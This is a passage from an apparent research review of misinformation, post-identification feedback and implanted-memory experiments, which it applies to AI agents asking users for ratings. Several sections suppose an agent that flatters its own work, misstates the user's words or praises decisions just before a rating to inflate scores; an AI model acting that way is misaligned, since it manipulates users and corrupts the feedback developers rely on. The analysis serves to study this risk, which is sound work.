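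In *The Fate of Memory*, Loftus, Schooler and Wagenaar (1985) replied that McCloskey and Zaragoza's hypothesis was plausible but that their test might not be sensitive enough. One reason is that correct guesses can hide memory loss. In the last row of the table, 10 people in 100 lose a memory, but half of them guess correctly, so the score falls by only five points.

The answers offered on a test could also hide some impairment. Belli, Lindsay and colleagues (1994), in *Memory impairment and source misattribution in postevent misinformation experiments*, point out that someone who sees "screwdriver" among the options may pick it at once and stop searching their memory. Without that option, the same person may search for longer and remember the hammer. In a 1989 experiment by Loftus and others, people taking the modified test were slower to choose the original detail if they had been misled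 about it. That delay fits blocking better than overwriting, since people could still retrieve the memory.

Payne and colleagues tried to settle the question by combining the published results. They found 48 comparisons in 13 articles and book chapters, and dropped four in which nearly everyone was right whether misled or not. Only 14 of the remaining 44 showed a significant effect on their own, but all 44 together did. People were right about 71.7% of the misled items and 75.8% of the control items. The misled score was lower in 30 of the 40 comparisons where the two scores differed.

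The gap is only four points partly because some people who don't remember the detail guess correctly. By the arithmetic used above, a score of 75.8% means that about 52 people in 100 remember the detail, and a score of 71.7% means that about 43 do. On that assumption, the false account caused roughly one in six of the people who would have remembered the detail to forget it, or at least to be unable to retrieve it during the test.

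The results vary widely around this average. In the 14 comparisons with at least a day between the event and the test, the gap averaged about seven points, compared with less than three in the other 30. This difference is hard to attribute to the delay alone, because researchers who plan a delayed test often make the event easier to remember so that people aren't merely guessing. In one set of experiments from 1992, people tested later had seen each slide for five seconds, while those tested the same day had seen each for 0.3 seconds. In addition, the five largest gaps in the collection, of 12 to 18 points, came from two studies of children.

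The gap was larger in experiments where people remembered the control items better (a correlation of 0.54), as in the later meta-analysis of 480 studies. Chance could explain this, because if people happen to do unusually well on the control items in an experiment, the gap in that experiment will also be large. Payne and colleagues answer that chance alone would also produce many large gaps in the opposite direction, and there are very few. The scarcity of such gaps is good evidence that misinformation does some harm on average. It is weaker evidence that the correlation isn't due to chance, because a small, constant effect combined with chance variation would produce the same pattern.

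### Asking about each detail separately

Two teams replaced the choice between tools with yes-or-no questions. In Belli's 1989 experiments, as Loftus and Hoffman describe them, each person answered a question about either the original tool ("Did you see a hammer?") or a new one ("Did you see a wrench?"), but not both.

Comparing answers to the two questions helps separate report bias from memory impairment. Someone who never noticed the hammer but accepted the screwdriver will say no to both the hammer and the wrench. If nothing else happened, misled people would say yes less often to both tools, by about the same amount. A larger drop for the hammer would suggest that people had lost a memory of it. Belli's misled participants said yes to the original tool less often than the others did, but they also correctly rejected the new one more often, so some of them had probably just accepted what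 they read.

Belli estimated how many correct answers about the original item came from a real memory of it. The figure was 32.6% when people had not been misled and 26% when they had, a drop of 6.6 percentage points, or about a fifth. Participants saw each slide for five seconds, read the false account five minutes later and took the test ten minutes after that. Loftus and Hoffman warn that the proportion could be quite different with other timings.

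Tversky and Tuchin (1989), in *A Reconciliation of the Evidence on Eyewitness Testimony*, asked each person about the original tool, the suggested one, and a new one. Misled people again said yes to the original less often, but they rejected the new tool as well as others did. They were more likely to say they had seen the suggested tool than the original, and they were very sure of it. Tversky and Tuchin took this as evidence against the claim that nothing happens to the original memory.

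Belli, Lindsay and colleagues made it even harder for report bias to explain the result. In their first experiment, 72 students saw the office slides and read an account that was wrong about two details. Twelve minutes after the slides, the researchers told the students that some of the account was inaccurate and asked them to write down every version of each object they remembered, whether from the slides or the account. A student who remembered both a hammer and a screwdriver could write both without deciding which source to trust.

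The students recalled 36.8% of the original details on which they had been misled and 47.2% of the others, the control items. Some of that gap came from guessing. A student who remembers reading "screwdriver" can write that down, whereas one who remembers no tool may guess "hammer" and be right by luck. To measure this effect, the researchers gave the same test to 36 people whose slides did not show the critical details. These people would have been right by luck on 7.8% of control items and 2.8% of misled ones, a difference that could account for about half the gap. The researchers then left out the two answers that people guessed most often and two that hardly anyone recalled. Guessing no longer favoured the control items, but the students still recalled only 36.5% of the misled details, compared with 49.0% of the others. Because the researchers chose these exclusions after seeing the data,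 they ran three more experiments with better control over guessing, and again found poorer recall of the details on which people had been misled.

### Telling people that the account was wrong

A person who writes down both tools has not said which one was in the slides. Lindsay (1990) tested whether people mistake a suggestion for something they saw by giving them a reason to leave the suggestion out of their answers. He adapted a method from Jacoby, Woloshyn and Kelley (1989) in which the instructions oppose the effect of the misinformation. Just before the test, he told participants that the later account contained no correct answers to any of the questions. Anyone who remembered hearing about the screwdriver in that account would know that "screwdriver" was wrong.

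According to Gamble, Lindsay made it hard for one group in the experiment to tell the sources apart. They watched the slides while a woman's voice described the events, then heard the same voice give the misleading account in the same session, at the same desks in the same dark room. They took the test two days later. Lindsay made it easy for the other group, who heard the misleading account two days after the slides, from a man, while standing beside their desks with the lights on. They took the test straight afterwards.

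The group with similar sources reported significantly more of the false details as things they had seen. Trust in the account or a wish to please the researcher can't easily explain these errors, since Lindsay had told everyone that the account was wrong. Lucky guessing is also an unlikely cause. The other group guessed more, giving more answers that had appeared in neither the slides nor the account, but reported fewer of the suggested details. The best explanation is that some people remembered the false detail and sincerely believed they had seen it in the slides.

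Lindsay changed the voice, the room and the timing together, so the experiment doesn't show how much each mattered. But the result qualifies the earlier finding that late misinformation is the most harmful. Here the more recent misinformation did less damage, because people knew it was false and could remember where it came from. A recap from an AI agent may be hard to separate from the original conversation, as the misinformation was from the event for Lindsay's first group, because the user reads both in the same window, in the same style and from the same agent.

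The experiment is better evidence of source confusion than of how often people lose a memory in real life. Gamble notes that researchers often ask about six details in the office slides, and only two of them, the thief's cigarettes and the contents of his toolbox, are connected with the theft. The other four are a coffee jar, a magazine, a mug and a soft-drink can. Many viewers would never have stored these, so they would have had no original memory for the false account to damage.

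### Accepting a false detail as one's own memory

By 1989 Loftus had changed her position. She and Hoffman thanked McCloskey and Zaragoza for showing that people can arrive at the same false report in different ways. In their view, most errors in the usual experiments came from people who accepted the misinformation as their own memory. They attributed some of the rest to memory impairment and very few to pure guessing.

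In a 1987 experiment by Donders, Schooler and Loftus, participants chose between the tool they had originally seen and the one suggested to them later, while the researchers timed them. Misled people who picked the suggested tool were highly confident, and their answers were the fastest in the experiment. The researchers ruled out guessing because someone who was guessing, or weighing one memory against another, should have needed more time.

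Loftus and Hoffman also rejected the idea that accepting misinformation is uninteresting if no memory has been lost. If Mike never saw the hammer but comes to remember a screwdriver as vividly as if he had seen it, he has gained a new, false memory. A fast, confident answer does not prove that this has happened, since a person may also be quick and sure about something they know they read. Lindsay's experiment provides some of the missing evidence, because his participants had good reason to leave out anything they knew they had only heard.

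The mix of causes should depend on timing. If months pass between Maria's remark and the police interview, Mike will probably have forgotten both tools and will guess. If months pass before Maria speaks to him and the police interview him soon afterwards, he will probably accept what she says.

### Recovering the truth

If a false account has overwritten a memory, no hint or warning will bring it back, and the person can learn the truth only from an outside record. If the memory is intact but hard to reach, a better cue or a longer search should help. People who have confused their sources need to know that the account was wrong and remember which details came from it. A warning should work at once for people who remember the truth but were deferring to the account. People who never stored the detail may drop the false answer after a warning, but they still won't know the true one.

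Warnings have had mixed results, as one would expect if all of these things happen. Christiaansen and Ochalek told people that an account of a shoplifting incident contained a few errors, and the misinformation effect disappeared. The students in the experiments by Belli, Lindsay and colleagues also knew about the errors but still recalled fewer of the original details.

Memory tests can provide evidence against overwriting in a particular case but can hardly establish it. If a warning about the misinformation brings back the original memory, that memory must have survived, but if the warning fails, another cue might still have worked. Tversky and Tuchin thought that the knowledge and tools of their time could not settle whether misinformation alters the stored memory itself, and Loftus and Hoffman agreed that settling the question would take a different type of research.

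Whether the original memory survives matters less for a rating than for a witness's testimony, because the developer receives only the score. In the Lisbon example, a user who remembers asking to land before noon might still defer to a recap that contradicts this memory and give the agent four stars. If the recap raises the score, training will make similar recaps more likely, even if the user's memory of the booking is unchanged.

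## How feedback changes what people remember of their own answers and experiences

Most of the experiments so far tested memory for things outside the person, such as a road sign or a tool. Remarks made afterwards can also change how people remember their own answers and impressions, which matter more for a delayed rating. People may have little to compare such remarks with, because they seldom form a judgement of their own experience that they could recall later.

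### Confirming an invented answer

Confirmatory feedback means telling people that their answer was right, whether or not it was. Zaragoza and colleagues (2001) studied its effect on answers that people knew they had made up. Participants watched a film clip. An interviewer then asked them about events that had not happened in it and pressed them to answer even if they had no idea. The interviewer confirmed some of the invented answers and responded neutrally to others. A week later, participants were more likely to remember an invented event as part of the film if the interviewer had confirmed it, and they were more confident about it. One to two months later, they were also more likely to mention the confirmed events without prompting.

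The participants supplied the false detail themselves, and the interviewer only approved it. Pressing people to invent an answer can produce false memories even without praise, but praise seems to strengthen them. Someone who remembers guessing has a reason to distrust the answer, and hearing "that's right" may remove that reason. A warning does not fully undo the effect. In a later experiment, people invented causes for events, and a week later they still reported more of the inventions the interviewer had confirmed, even though the experimenters had warned them that the interview was misleading. These studies used human interviewers, but researchers have since tested a chatbot that praised wrong answers.

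### Praise after a mistaken identification

Police officers sometimes tell a witness that the person they picked out of a lineup is the suspect. Wells and Bradfield (1998) tested how such a remark affects what the witness says later, in an experiment described in *Cross-Examination Fails to Safeguard Against Feedback Effects on Eyewitness Testimony* (Lebensfeld and Smalarz, 2022). The 352 participants watched security footage of a gunman entering a shop, then tried to pick him out from five photographs. His photograph was not among them, so every choice was wrong. The experimenter told some participants, "Good. You identified the actual suspect," and told others nothing.

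A short time later, participants answered the kind of questions witnesses hear in court. Those who had received praise remembered being more certain when they made their choice, having a better view of the gunman and paying more attention to his face. Sydney Criminal Lawyers' *It Was Him! Problems with Identification Evidence* reports that 50% of the praised participants said they had been "positive" about their choice, compared with 15% of those who heard nothing. The praise came after they had watched the footage and made the choice, so it could not have changed their view, attention or certainty at the time.

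In 2003, Wells, Olson and Charman repeated the experiment with 253 students, who watched a video of a man planting a bomb on a roof (*Distorted Retrospective Eyewitness Reports as Functions of Feedback and Delay*). The culprit was again missing from the lineup, and the experimenter encouraged hesitant students to pick someone. Some students then heard that they had chosen the suspect, some heard that the suspect was a different person in the lineup, and some heard neither. The ranges in the table cover groups that received the feedback or answered the questions at different times.

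| What students recalled | No feedback | Told they were right | Told they were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certainty when choosing | 37–44% | 64–76% | 37–49% |
| Quality of view (0–10) | 6.2–6.3 | 7.2–7.8 | 5.1–6.2 |
| Attention to the man's face (0–10) | 5.4–5.5 | 6.3–6.7 | 4.4–5.0 |
| Willingness to testify (0–10) | 2.9–3.0 | 4.9–6.3 | 1.9–3.4 |

Praise made students remember being more certain of their answers, by 1.19 standard deviations. Telling students they were wrong had no reliable effect on how certain they remembered being, although it had lowered remembered certainty in a 1998 study.

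The timing of the feedback and the questions made no reliable difference either. Some students heard the feedback immediately and others two days later, and some of those who heard it immediately did not answer the questions until two days later. Suggestions can wear off in that time, as in a 1996 experiment by Windschitl in which misleading labels on faces caused errors on an immediate test but not after 48 hours. Wells and colleagues found no such fading in the effect of praise, but they warn that their experiment had only modest power to detect an effect of delay.

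Many other researchers have found the same effect. *Memory distortion in eyewitnesses* (Douglass and Steblay, 2006) combined the early experiments and found that feedback had large effects on how certain witnesses remembered being, how good a view they remembered having, and how much attention they remembered paying. The effects were smaller for more objective questions, such as how long the culprit was in view. *The eyewitness post-identification feedback effect 15 years later* (Steblay, Wells and Douglass, 2014) extended the analysis to 7,000 participants from North America, Europe and Australia. Slides published by the National Academies give average effects of 0.58 standard deviations for view and 0.48 for attention. Both are smaller than the 2003 result of 0.98, which combined view, attention and seven other measures. A rating of an agent is more like the subjective questions than the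 objective ones, so on this evidence it should be among the easier judgments for feedback to change.

### Why praise changes the answer

Wells and Bradfield argued in 1999 that witnesses never store a judgement of how sure they were or how well they could see. When asked, they work out an answer from what they know by then, for example, "I picked the right man, so I must have had a good view." To test this, the researchers had some witnesses spend three minutes thinking privately about their certainty, view and attention before receiving any feedback. The feedback then had little effect on their answers, presumably because they had an earlier judgement to recall.

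Wells and colleagues expected students who waited two days for feedback to form their own opinions in the meantime and resist the feedback better, but they did not. Most of the students may never have considered how good their view was until someone asked.

If this explanation is right, people may have no stored judgement for praise to overwrite. A user who never decided how well an agent handled a booking must also form a judgement when asked for a rating, and the agent's latest remarks are part of the available evidence.

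Bradfield, Wells and Olson (2002) found that praise raises the certainty of mistaken witnesses more than that of witnesses who chose correctly, which narrows the gap between the two groups. *Postidentification Feedback Affects Real Eyewitnesses* reports on 134 witnesses to real crimes in Britain, who answered questions about their memory before and after learning whether they had picked the suspect. Before they learned this, their answers to several questions reliably distinguished those who had picked the suspect from those who had picked someone else. Smalarz and Wells (2014) found that people judging testimony were worse at telling accurate witnesses from mistaken ones when the witnesses had received confirming feedback. If an agent's praise most raised the scores given by users it had served badly, developers would have the same difficulty telling good work from bad.

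Witnesses are poor judges of whether feedback has influenced them. In the 2003 experiment, 65% of students who received praise denied that it affected how certain they said they were. Yet among students who denied any influence, average certainty was 26 points higher after praise (67%) than after being told they were wrong (41%). The gap was about the same, at 29 points, among those who admitted being influenced (76% and 47%).

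Direct questioning may lead more witnesses to admit that feedback influenced them, but these admissions don't help evaluators much. Lebensfeld and Smalarz had witnesses cross-examined, and most conceded that the feedback might have influenced some or all of what they recalled. The 128 people who evaluated the testimony were no better at spotting mistaken witnesses when they had watched the cross-examination. Someone who knows that a remark may have raised a witness's certainty still doesn't know how certain the witness was before it.

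### Altering a record of what someone said

Misinformation can also be a false record of a person's own answer. Research on such false records grew out of experiments on "choice blindness", the failure to notice a mismatch between what one chose and what one is later told one chose. *(Choice) Blind Justice* (Cochran, Greenspan and colleagues, 2018) reviews these experiments. In one, shoppers tasted two jams, picked a favourite and tasted it again, but the researchers had secretly switched the jams. Two-thirds of the shoppers did not notice. In another, people chose the more attractive of two faces, and the experimenter sometimes handed them the photograph they had rejected. They noticed the switch only 26% of the time. Some explained their choice by praising earrings worn only by the woman they had rejected.

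Cochran (2015), in *Consequences of Choice Blindness on Memory*, applied the idea to eyewitnesses. He analysed results from 165 students, who watched online slides of someone stealing a woman's wallet. They answered ten questions about details such as the thief's height, each on a 15-point scale. Later they saw their answers again, but Cochran had moved three of them by four points, so a student who remembered a thief of 5 feet 10 inches might read 5 feet 8 or 6 feet. He told half the students that the answers were their own and the other half that they came from another participant. After a break, everyone answered the original questions again.

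Students kept their original answer on 39% of the altered items and 59% of the others. Seeing their true answers to the other seven questions could account for part of that difference. But when students changed an answer that Cochran had altered, they moved towards the false version 81.5% of the time. The average shift was about one point out of the four. Between 4% and 36% of the students suspected something about the study's purpose, depending on how strictly one counts.

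By one measure, the false answers influenced students more when they thought the answers were someone else's than when they thought the answers were their own. By another measure, there was no difference. So people do not seem to trust a statement more because it is attributed to them. A false record of a person's own words may be unusual because the person has a chance to recognise it as false.

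*Memory blindness* (Cochran, Greenspan and colleagues, 2016) reports an experiment of this design and another on lineups. In the lineup experiment, people watched a man steal a car stereo and then picked him out from six photographs. The researchers later showed some of them a different photograph, presented it as the one they had picked, and asked them to explain the choice. More than half did not notice the switch. When they saw the lineup again, 54% of this group changed their choice, compared with 13% of those who had noticed. *Self-delivered misinformation* (Stille, Norin and Sikström, 2017) adds that 57% of the changed choices went to the face in the substituted photograph. Random switching among the five other faces would have produced about 20%.

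Noticing the switch seems to protect people, but the researchers could not randomly assign who noticed it. Those who missed it may have had weaker memories of the thief and might have changed their minds more often anyway.

Stille and colleagues tested the idea face to face with 54 volunteers, who watched a film of a kidnapping and marked how far they agreed with 20 statements about it. An experimenter used hidden stickers to change three of each person's marks, usually by enough to turn one answer into another. A second experimenter then discussed the answers with them. Participants corrected 61% of the altered answers, but most assumed that they had misread the statement or marked the wrong end of the line. Only eight people suspected tampering.

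Of the altered answers that people accepted, 68% had moved towards the false version on a second questionnaire a few minutes later. People changed only 19% of the answers that the experimenter had not altered. Even when people corrected an altered answer, 64% of their new marks fell on the false side of their original mark. The second questionnaire came straight after the discussion, so some people may have been standing by a position they had just defended, without any lasting change in memory.

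Other attempts have produced much weaker results. Stille and colleagues describe laboratory experiments by Sagana and others in which people accepted a switched lineup photograph at most 6% of the time. A day later, only two of 37 people chose differently, and neither chose the face the experimenters had suggested.

Delay may explain some of the variation. Sauerland and colleagues (2013) altered people's answers about how often they had done things such as shoplifting, so that "never" became "sometimes". When participants saw the altered answers in the same session, they missed about 15% of the changes. In a follow-up with a week's delay, 36% of participants missed the change. People who can overlook a false admission of theft after a week could presumably also overlook a small change to what they had said about a hotel.

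Something similar happened in a criminal case in Oregon. Sheryl Hilde survived a 2003 campsite shooting that killed her husband. She could not pick the suspect, Samuel Lawson, out of a lineup, but police asked her leading questions in hospital until she identified him as the attacker. Weeks later she did not remember that interview. An investigator asked her to review her answers, and she came to remember Lawson as the gunman. At the trial she said that she "always knew it was him". Lawson was convicted, but prosecutors dropped the charges in 2014 after an appeal. No one can say whether Hilde's memory changed because of the leading questions, the review of her answers, her severe injuries or her medication.

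### Changing how good or bad something seemed

Altered records can change people's evaluations as well as the details they remember. Johansson and colleagues repeated the experiment with the two faces, then asked people to choose between the same pairs again. People made the same choice 93% of the time when the experimenter had handed them the right photograph and 57% of the time when the experimenter had switched it, including 43% of the time when they had missed the switch. They also rated the rejected face as more attractive after being told they had chosen it. The researchers asked which face people preferred now, so the false record had changed their current opinion, whether or not it also changed their memory of the earlier one.

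An experiment on psychological symptoms by Merckelbach, Jelicic and Pieters (2011) comes closest to testing a delayed rating. Participants rated how often they had each of 90 symptoms, from 0 ("not at all") to 4 ("all the time"). The researchers then raised two of each person's scores by two points and asked them to talk about those symptoms. About 63% of participants accepted both false scores. When they rated their symptoms again, both immediately and a week later, they rated those two higher than the comparison symptoms. Participants who had noticed the changes did not. The two groups had reported similar symptoms at the start, so a difference in health is less likely to explain the result, but they may still have differed in how firmly they held their original ratings.

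Henkel and Mather (2007) showed that falsely reminding people of what they chose can also change how they remember the reasons for the choice. People chose between pairs of options, such as two cars that each had good and bad features. A week later the researchers reminded them of their choices, sometimes falsely, and asked which features had belonged to which option. People attributed more of the good features to whichever option they believed they had chosen, even when those features had not appeared in the original descriptions.

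Braun (1999) gave people a flattering description of a product they had already tried, rather than false information about themselves as in the experiments above. Participants tasted orange juice, some of it deliberately made unpleasant, and some participants then saw an advertisement that praised the taste. They remembered the juice as better than the other participants did. Braun attributes this to source confusion, in which people mistake what the advertisement said for what they tasted. They could also have rated the juice higher because their standard for good juice had changed.

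### The same changes in the Lisbon case

In the trip-booking example, each kind of false information could enter the later conversation about the late flight in a different way.

| False information | What it changes | Who supplies it | What people noticed in the experiments | What the agent might do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confirming an invented answer | A detail of the event | The person, with the interviewer's approval | They knew they were inventing when they answered | Ask why no morning flight was possible, then confirm the user's guess that they were full |
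| Praising a decision | Recalled certainty, view and attention | The experimenter | Most denied that the praise had influenced them | Tell the user that accepting the later flight was the right decision, so that the user recalls having had fewer doubts |
| Altering a recorded answer | What the person believes they said | The experimenter, usually in the person's own name | From nearly everyone to fewer than half, depending on the study | State that the user had called the afternoon flight "fine" |
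| Advertising after the experience | The remembered quality | The seller | They knew they had seen an advertisement | Describe the booking as smooth and well planned just before asking for a rating |

The altered answer would be the easiest to expose, since the user could look up what they had written, and it would also conflict with their memory of being annoyed. The praise and the flattering description are harder to check because they contain little that a transcript could contradict. For example, a user can't confirm that a booking was "smooth" the way they can confirm that the flight landed at four.

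The experiments also differ in what the source had to gain. The interviewers and experimenters were not asking people to rate them, whereas an advertisement describes the seller's own product. An agent that reviews its own work before asking for a score has an interest similar to the seller's. People often discount a source with an obvious interest, as they did with the driver's lawyer in Dodd and Bradshaw's experiment. But an advertisement still influenced Braun's participants, and an agent's recap is less obviously self-interested than an advertisement.

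## Suggested events that never happened, and how false memories are counted

In the experiments described so far, people watched, tasted or chose something, and false information changed part of their memory of it. Suggestion can also make people remember a whole event that never happened. Psychologists began to test this in the early 1990s, when some of them feared that therapists searching for forgotten childhood abuse were giving clients false memories of abuse. In their experiments, they suggested milder childhood events.

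### Lost in the shopping mall

Loftus and Pickrell (1995) ran the first of these experiments with 24 people. *Current state of ‘lost in the mall’* (Drouin, Ross and Cornelius, 2025) describes the procedure. A parent or adult sibling supplied three true stories from the participant's childhood and confirmed that the participant had not been lost in a mall at about the age of five. The researchers added a false story, in which the participant got lost while shopping and cried until an elderly woman came to help. They tailored it to each person with real details, such as where the family used to shop. Participants read the four stories in a booklet, wrote down what they remembered of each, and discussed them in two interviews over the following weeks.

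By the end, the researchers judged that six of the 24 participants (25%) had reported a full or partial memory of being lost. Loftus and Pickrell called this an "existence proof" and said they could not estimate how many people are susceptible. With so few participants, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 12% to 45%.

In *Lost in the Mall Again*, Murphy, Dawson and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment in Ireland with 123 people and registered their analysis plan in advance. They excluded another 63 people whose relatives thought they might once have been lost in a shopping centre. The interviewers asked open questions and encouraged people who remembered nothing to keep trying, with prompts such as "Think about it a bit more, it might come back to you".

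The share of people the researchers coded as having a false memory rose from 15% in the written booklet to 19% in the first interview and 35% in the second. In the second interview, one participant who had remembered nothing in the first described running down some stairs into a shop and meeting a kind old woman with grey hair and a navy skirt. Reports of the true events also rose, from 75% to 87%, so repeated questioning seems to have brought out more memories of both real and invented events.

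The researchers coded 33 of the 43 false memories as partial and ten as full. These 43 people rated the clarity of the false event at 3.2 out of 10 on average, compared with 6.1 for the true events, and they were much less willing to testify that the false event had happened than that the true ones had. When the interviewers revealed that one of the four stories was invented, 85% of all participants correctly identified it.

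Before revealing this, the interviewers had asked participants directly whether they remembered each event. Only 14% said they remembered being lost, and another 52% said they didn't remember it but believed it had happened. The coders were also more generous than the participants about the true events, but by a smaller margin (87% against 75%). The coders worked on the project and knew its hypotheses, and they often disagreed with one another. On a scale where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement, two coders reading the same account scored 0.60.

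Outside observers counted even more of the reports as memories. Murphy and colleagues gave extracts from 111 of the interviews to 1,006 mock jurors, who thought the speaker was remembering the event in 39% of cases, though only 12% of the speakers had said they remembered it. Murphy and colleagues conclude that implanted memories can convince observers, but these jurors were easy to convince. When the speaker claimed to remember being lost, 70% of jurors thought it had really happened, and 58% thought so even when the speaker neither remembered nor believed it.

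### From a transcript to a count

Researchers can't observe a memory, so they read what a person said and decide whether it describes one. Some teams counted anyone who added a detail that was not in the suggested story, while others also required the person to claim to remember the event. Published rates of false memories in healthy young adults ranged from 0%, for having an enema as a child, to 65%, for getting into trouble with a teacher.

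In *A Mega-analysis of Memory Reports from Eight Peer-reviewed False Memory Implantation Studies*, Scoboria, Wade and colleagues (2016) applied a single set of rules to the original transcripts of the final interviews with 423 people from eight studies. The invented events included a hot-air balloon ride and spilling punch on the bride's parents at a wedding. Pairs of raters scored seven features of each interview: whether the person accepted the story, added to it, described images, told it coherently, expressed emotion, claimed to remember it, and did not reject it at the end.

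Only four of the seven determine the category. To count as having a false memory, a person must accept the story at least moderately, add something to it, describe at least one sensory image, and not end by saying they have no memory of the event.

| Category | What raters found | Share of the 423 people | Claimed to remember |
|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | No acceptance of the story | 36.2% | None |
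| Accepted | Some acceptance, but too little detail or acceptance for a memory | 23.0% | 8% |
| Partial false memory | Moderate acceptance, with any added detail and any imagery | 8.5% | 36% |
| Full false memory | Moderate acceptance, with at least moderate detail and imagery | 10.8% | 91%, combined with the next row |
| Robust false memory | High acceptance, with at least moderate detail and imagery | 11.1% | 91%, combined with the row above |
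| Rejected | A vivid account, but the person denied having a memory | 10.4% | Not counted |

The three kinds of false memory add up to 30.4%. Scoboria and colleagues did not require the words "I remember", because people may say them to cooperate with the interviewer, much as a suspect may confess without believing in their own guilt. The rate also depends on their other thresholds. It falls to 22% if partial memories don't count, and rises to 53% if everyone who accepted the story to some degree counts.

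The choice of coding scheme can greatly change the measured rate of false memories. Shaw and Porter (2015) falsely told students that they had committed a theft or an assault in early adolescence and had been in contact with the police. After three interviews that used strong social pressure, the researchers judged that 70% of these students had formed rich false memories. Drouin and colleagues report that Wade and others recoded the same transcripts with two established schemes and found rates of 30% and 26%. Many of the remaining students had apparently accepted the accusation or speculated about it without recalling any crime.

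The rate also depends on what researchers do to participants. In the pooled analysis, it was 46.1% when researchers gave people a written story with personal details and asked them to imagine the event, without showing them a picture of it. It was 26.3% across all other conditions. The studies differed in other ways too, so the techniques may not explain the whole gap.

In a more direct comparison, one of the eight studies, Lindsay and others (2004) told students that they had once put slime in a teacher's desk, and showed some of them their real class photograph from that year. The photograph contained no evidence of the prank, but 65% of those who saw it formed false memories, compared with 23% of the others. An accurate record can therefore make a false story about the same period easier to accept or imagine. Similarly, a recap that correctly lists the hotel and the price might make a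 false claim about the morning flights more persuasive.

### The case against the high rates

Brewin and Andrews (2016), in *Creating Memories for False Autobiographical Events in Childhood*, argue that most of these counts include people who would not say they had a memory. They distinguish between believing that an event happened, having a recollective experience such as a visual image, and being confident that the image is accurate. In their view, a full memory requires both the experience and the confidence. They estimate that implantation studies produced some recollective experience in 47% of participants on average, but a full memory in only 15%.

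A simple answer can make a false belief look like a false memory. Smeets and others (2009) asked Dutch participants about film of the assassination of the politician Pim Fortuyn, although no such film exists. Two-thirds seemed to say they remembered seeing it. More detailed questions showed that 80% of these people meant only that they believed they had seen it, leaving about 13% of the sample with anything like a recollection.

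In other experiments, researchers gave people false feedback suggesting that they had probably been sick after eating a particular food as children, or had loved asparagus the first time they tried it. People's belief in the suggested event usually rose, but in most studies by two points or less on an eight-point scale. The average almost always stayed on the "did not happen" side. Brewin and Andrews suggest that such results may reflect weaker disbelief rather than positive belief.

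In 2024 the two critics reanalysed the Irish interviews, which Murphy and colleagues had made public. They checked each interview for six core details, which were being lost, crying, the place, the elderly woman, the reunion with the family, and the participant's age. The 43 people coded as having false memories recalled about one and a half of these on average. The ten with full memories averaged 2.7, and two of them did not explicitly recall being lost. Of the 33 with partial memories, 13 recalled none of the six. Royal Holloway's *New research interrogates implanting and judgements of false memory* (2025) quotes Brewin saying that participants "are cautious in what they claim to remember".

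The reanalysis also found that about half of the 43 had described an experience that might have been real, such as getting lost in another place. By subtraction, so had about a fifth of the other participants. Many children get lost, and relatives may not know or remember. Of the 186 people who started the Irish study, a third had to leave because a relative thought they might have been lost in a shopping centre. Andrews and Brewin conclude that the true rate of false memories could be as low as 4%, or about five people.

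### What the replies answer

Wade, Loftus and others responded in *Still Lost in the Mall* that false memories can be expected to contain pieces of real ones, as any reconstructed memory does. Someone who was once lost on a beach and now remembers being lost in Dunnes Stores has a false memory of being lost in the shop, even if the fear is real. They also argued that a memory with gaps and errors still counts as a memory, since memories of real events have them too, and that even a low rate of false memories can matter in practice.

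Murphy and Greene (2025), in *Who Got Lost in the Mall?*, object to counting details. According to Drouin and colleagues, the pair point out that none of the people with full memories mentioned their age, which rarely comes up when someone tells a story. The count also gives the name of the shopping centre as much weight as being lost, and leaves out how clear the memory seemed to the person.

These are good reasons to doubt the 4% figure, but they give less support to the 35% figure. A person who recalls none of the six details may remember something about the shop, but hardly remembers getting lost in it. The best estimate of what the procedure itself achieved may be 9%. Of the 105 people who reported no memory in the booklet, nine judged after only two interviews that they remembered being lost.

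Even some of those nine might have remembered a real event. Murphy and colleagues looked for participants who reported a memory in the booklet and still claimed it after learning about the deception. They found three, and leaving them out lowers the rate only from 35% to 33%. But this check would miss anyone whose real memory came back during the interviews. The experiment also lacked a baseline like the one in the three-step experiment, because everyone read that a relative had confirmed the event before answering the questions.

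Suggestion can lead some people to recollect parts of an event that did not happen to them, and the critics accept this. The studies with balloon rides and spilled punch make it unlikely that real episodes explain all the cases. The Irish data leave little doubt that many more people accept such a story than recall it, and that researchers count more of the responses as memories than participants do. Researchers cannot tell how many participants adapted a real experience, because no one has an independent record of their childhoods. No single percentage describes how susceptible people are, as Scoboria and colleagues argued when they criticised the 15% estimate for averaging over very different procedures.

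### Three results that need separate names

Experiments with AI avoid one of these problems because the researchers can choose the event and know exactly what happened. But researchers can still confuse three different results: a "yes" on a questionnaire, a confident "yes", and a described recollection. A study should report which of these it found before claiming to have produced false memories.

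In the Lisbon example, a researcher might ask the user whether the agent had checked the morning flights. A "yes" could be a guess or a repetition of the recap, and a user who is certain may simply trust the agent. The evidence of a false memory is much stronger if the user describes watching a list of fully booked flights appear on the screen, though the recap mentioned no list.

People can believe that an event happened without remembering it, so asking how confident they are can't replace having them describe the event in their own words. In two of the studies that Scoboria and colleagues pooled, 28% of people gave the highest possible rating to their belief that the invented event had happened. Average belief did not reliably differ between people with full false memories and people with none. A tenth of all participants in the pooled analysis gave vivid accounts of the event and then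 denied remembering it.

A user who believes a suggested event happened may change their rating even without remembering it. Bernstein, Scoboria and Arnold (2015) combined eight experiments, with 1,369 people in total, on false childhood experiences with food. Believing the experience had happened changed what people said they wanted to eat, whether or not they remembered it.

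## Chatbots that question witnesses or discuss what people have read

A chatbot can ask a witness leading questions, as a printed questionnaire can, but it can also react to the answers. In *Conversational AI Powered by Large Language Models Amplifies False Memories*, Chan, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) tested whether a chatbot's reactions make people more likely to report things they never saw. Most of the researchers worked at the MIT Media Lab, and Elizabeth Loftus was a co-author.

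### An interviewer with instructions to confirm mistakes

The 200 participants watched a silent security video of an armed robbery at a shop. It lasted two and a half minutes, and they could not pause or replay it. They then played Pac-Man for another two and a half minutes before the researchers randomly assigned 50 people to each of four groups.

The control group answered no questions at this stage. A second group filled in an online form with 25 yes-or-no questions about the robbery. A third group answered the same questions in a chat window, where a scripted program moved to the next question whatever they typed. The fourth group answered them in a conversation with GPT-4, an OpenAI language model, which commented on each answer. The researchers told both chatbot groups that they were talking to an AI police chatbot.

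Five of the 25 questions presented a false detail as fact, as Loftus's question about the barn did. One was about a security camera in front of the store "where the robbers dropped off the car", although the robbers had arrived on foot. The other false details were a knife, a backpack for the cash, a brown hoodie and a tattoo.

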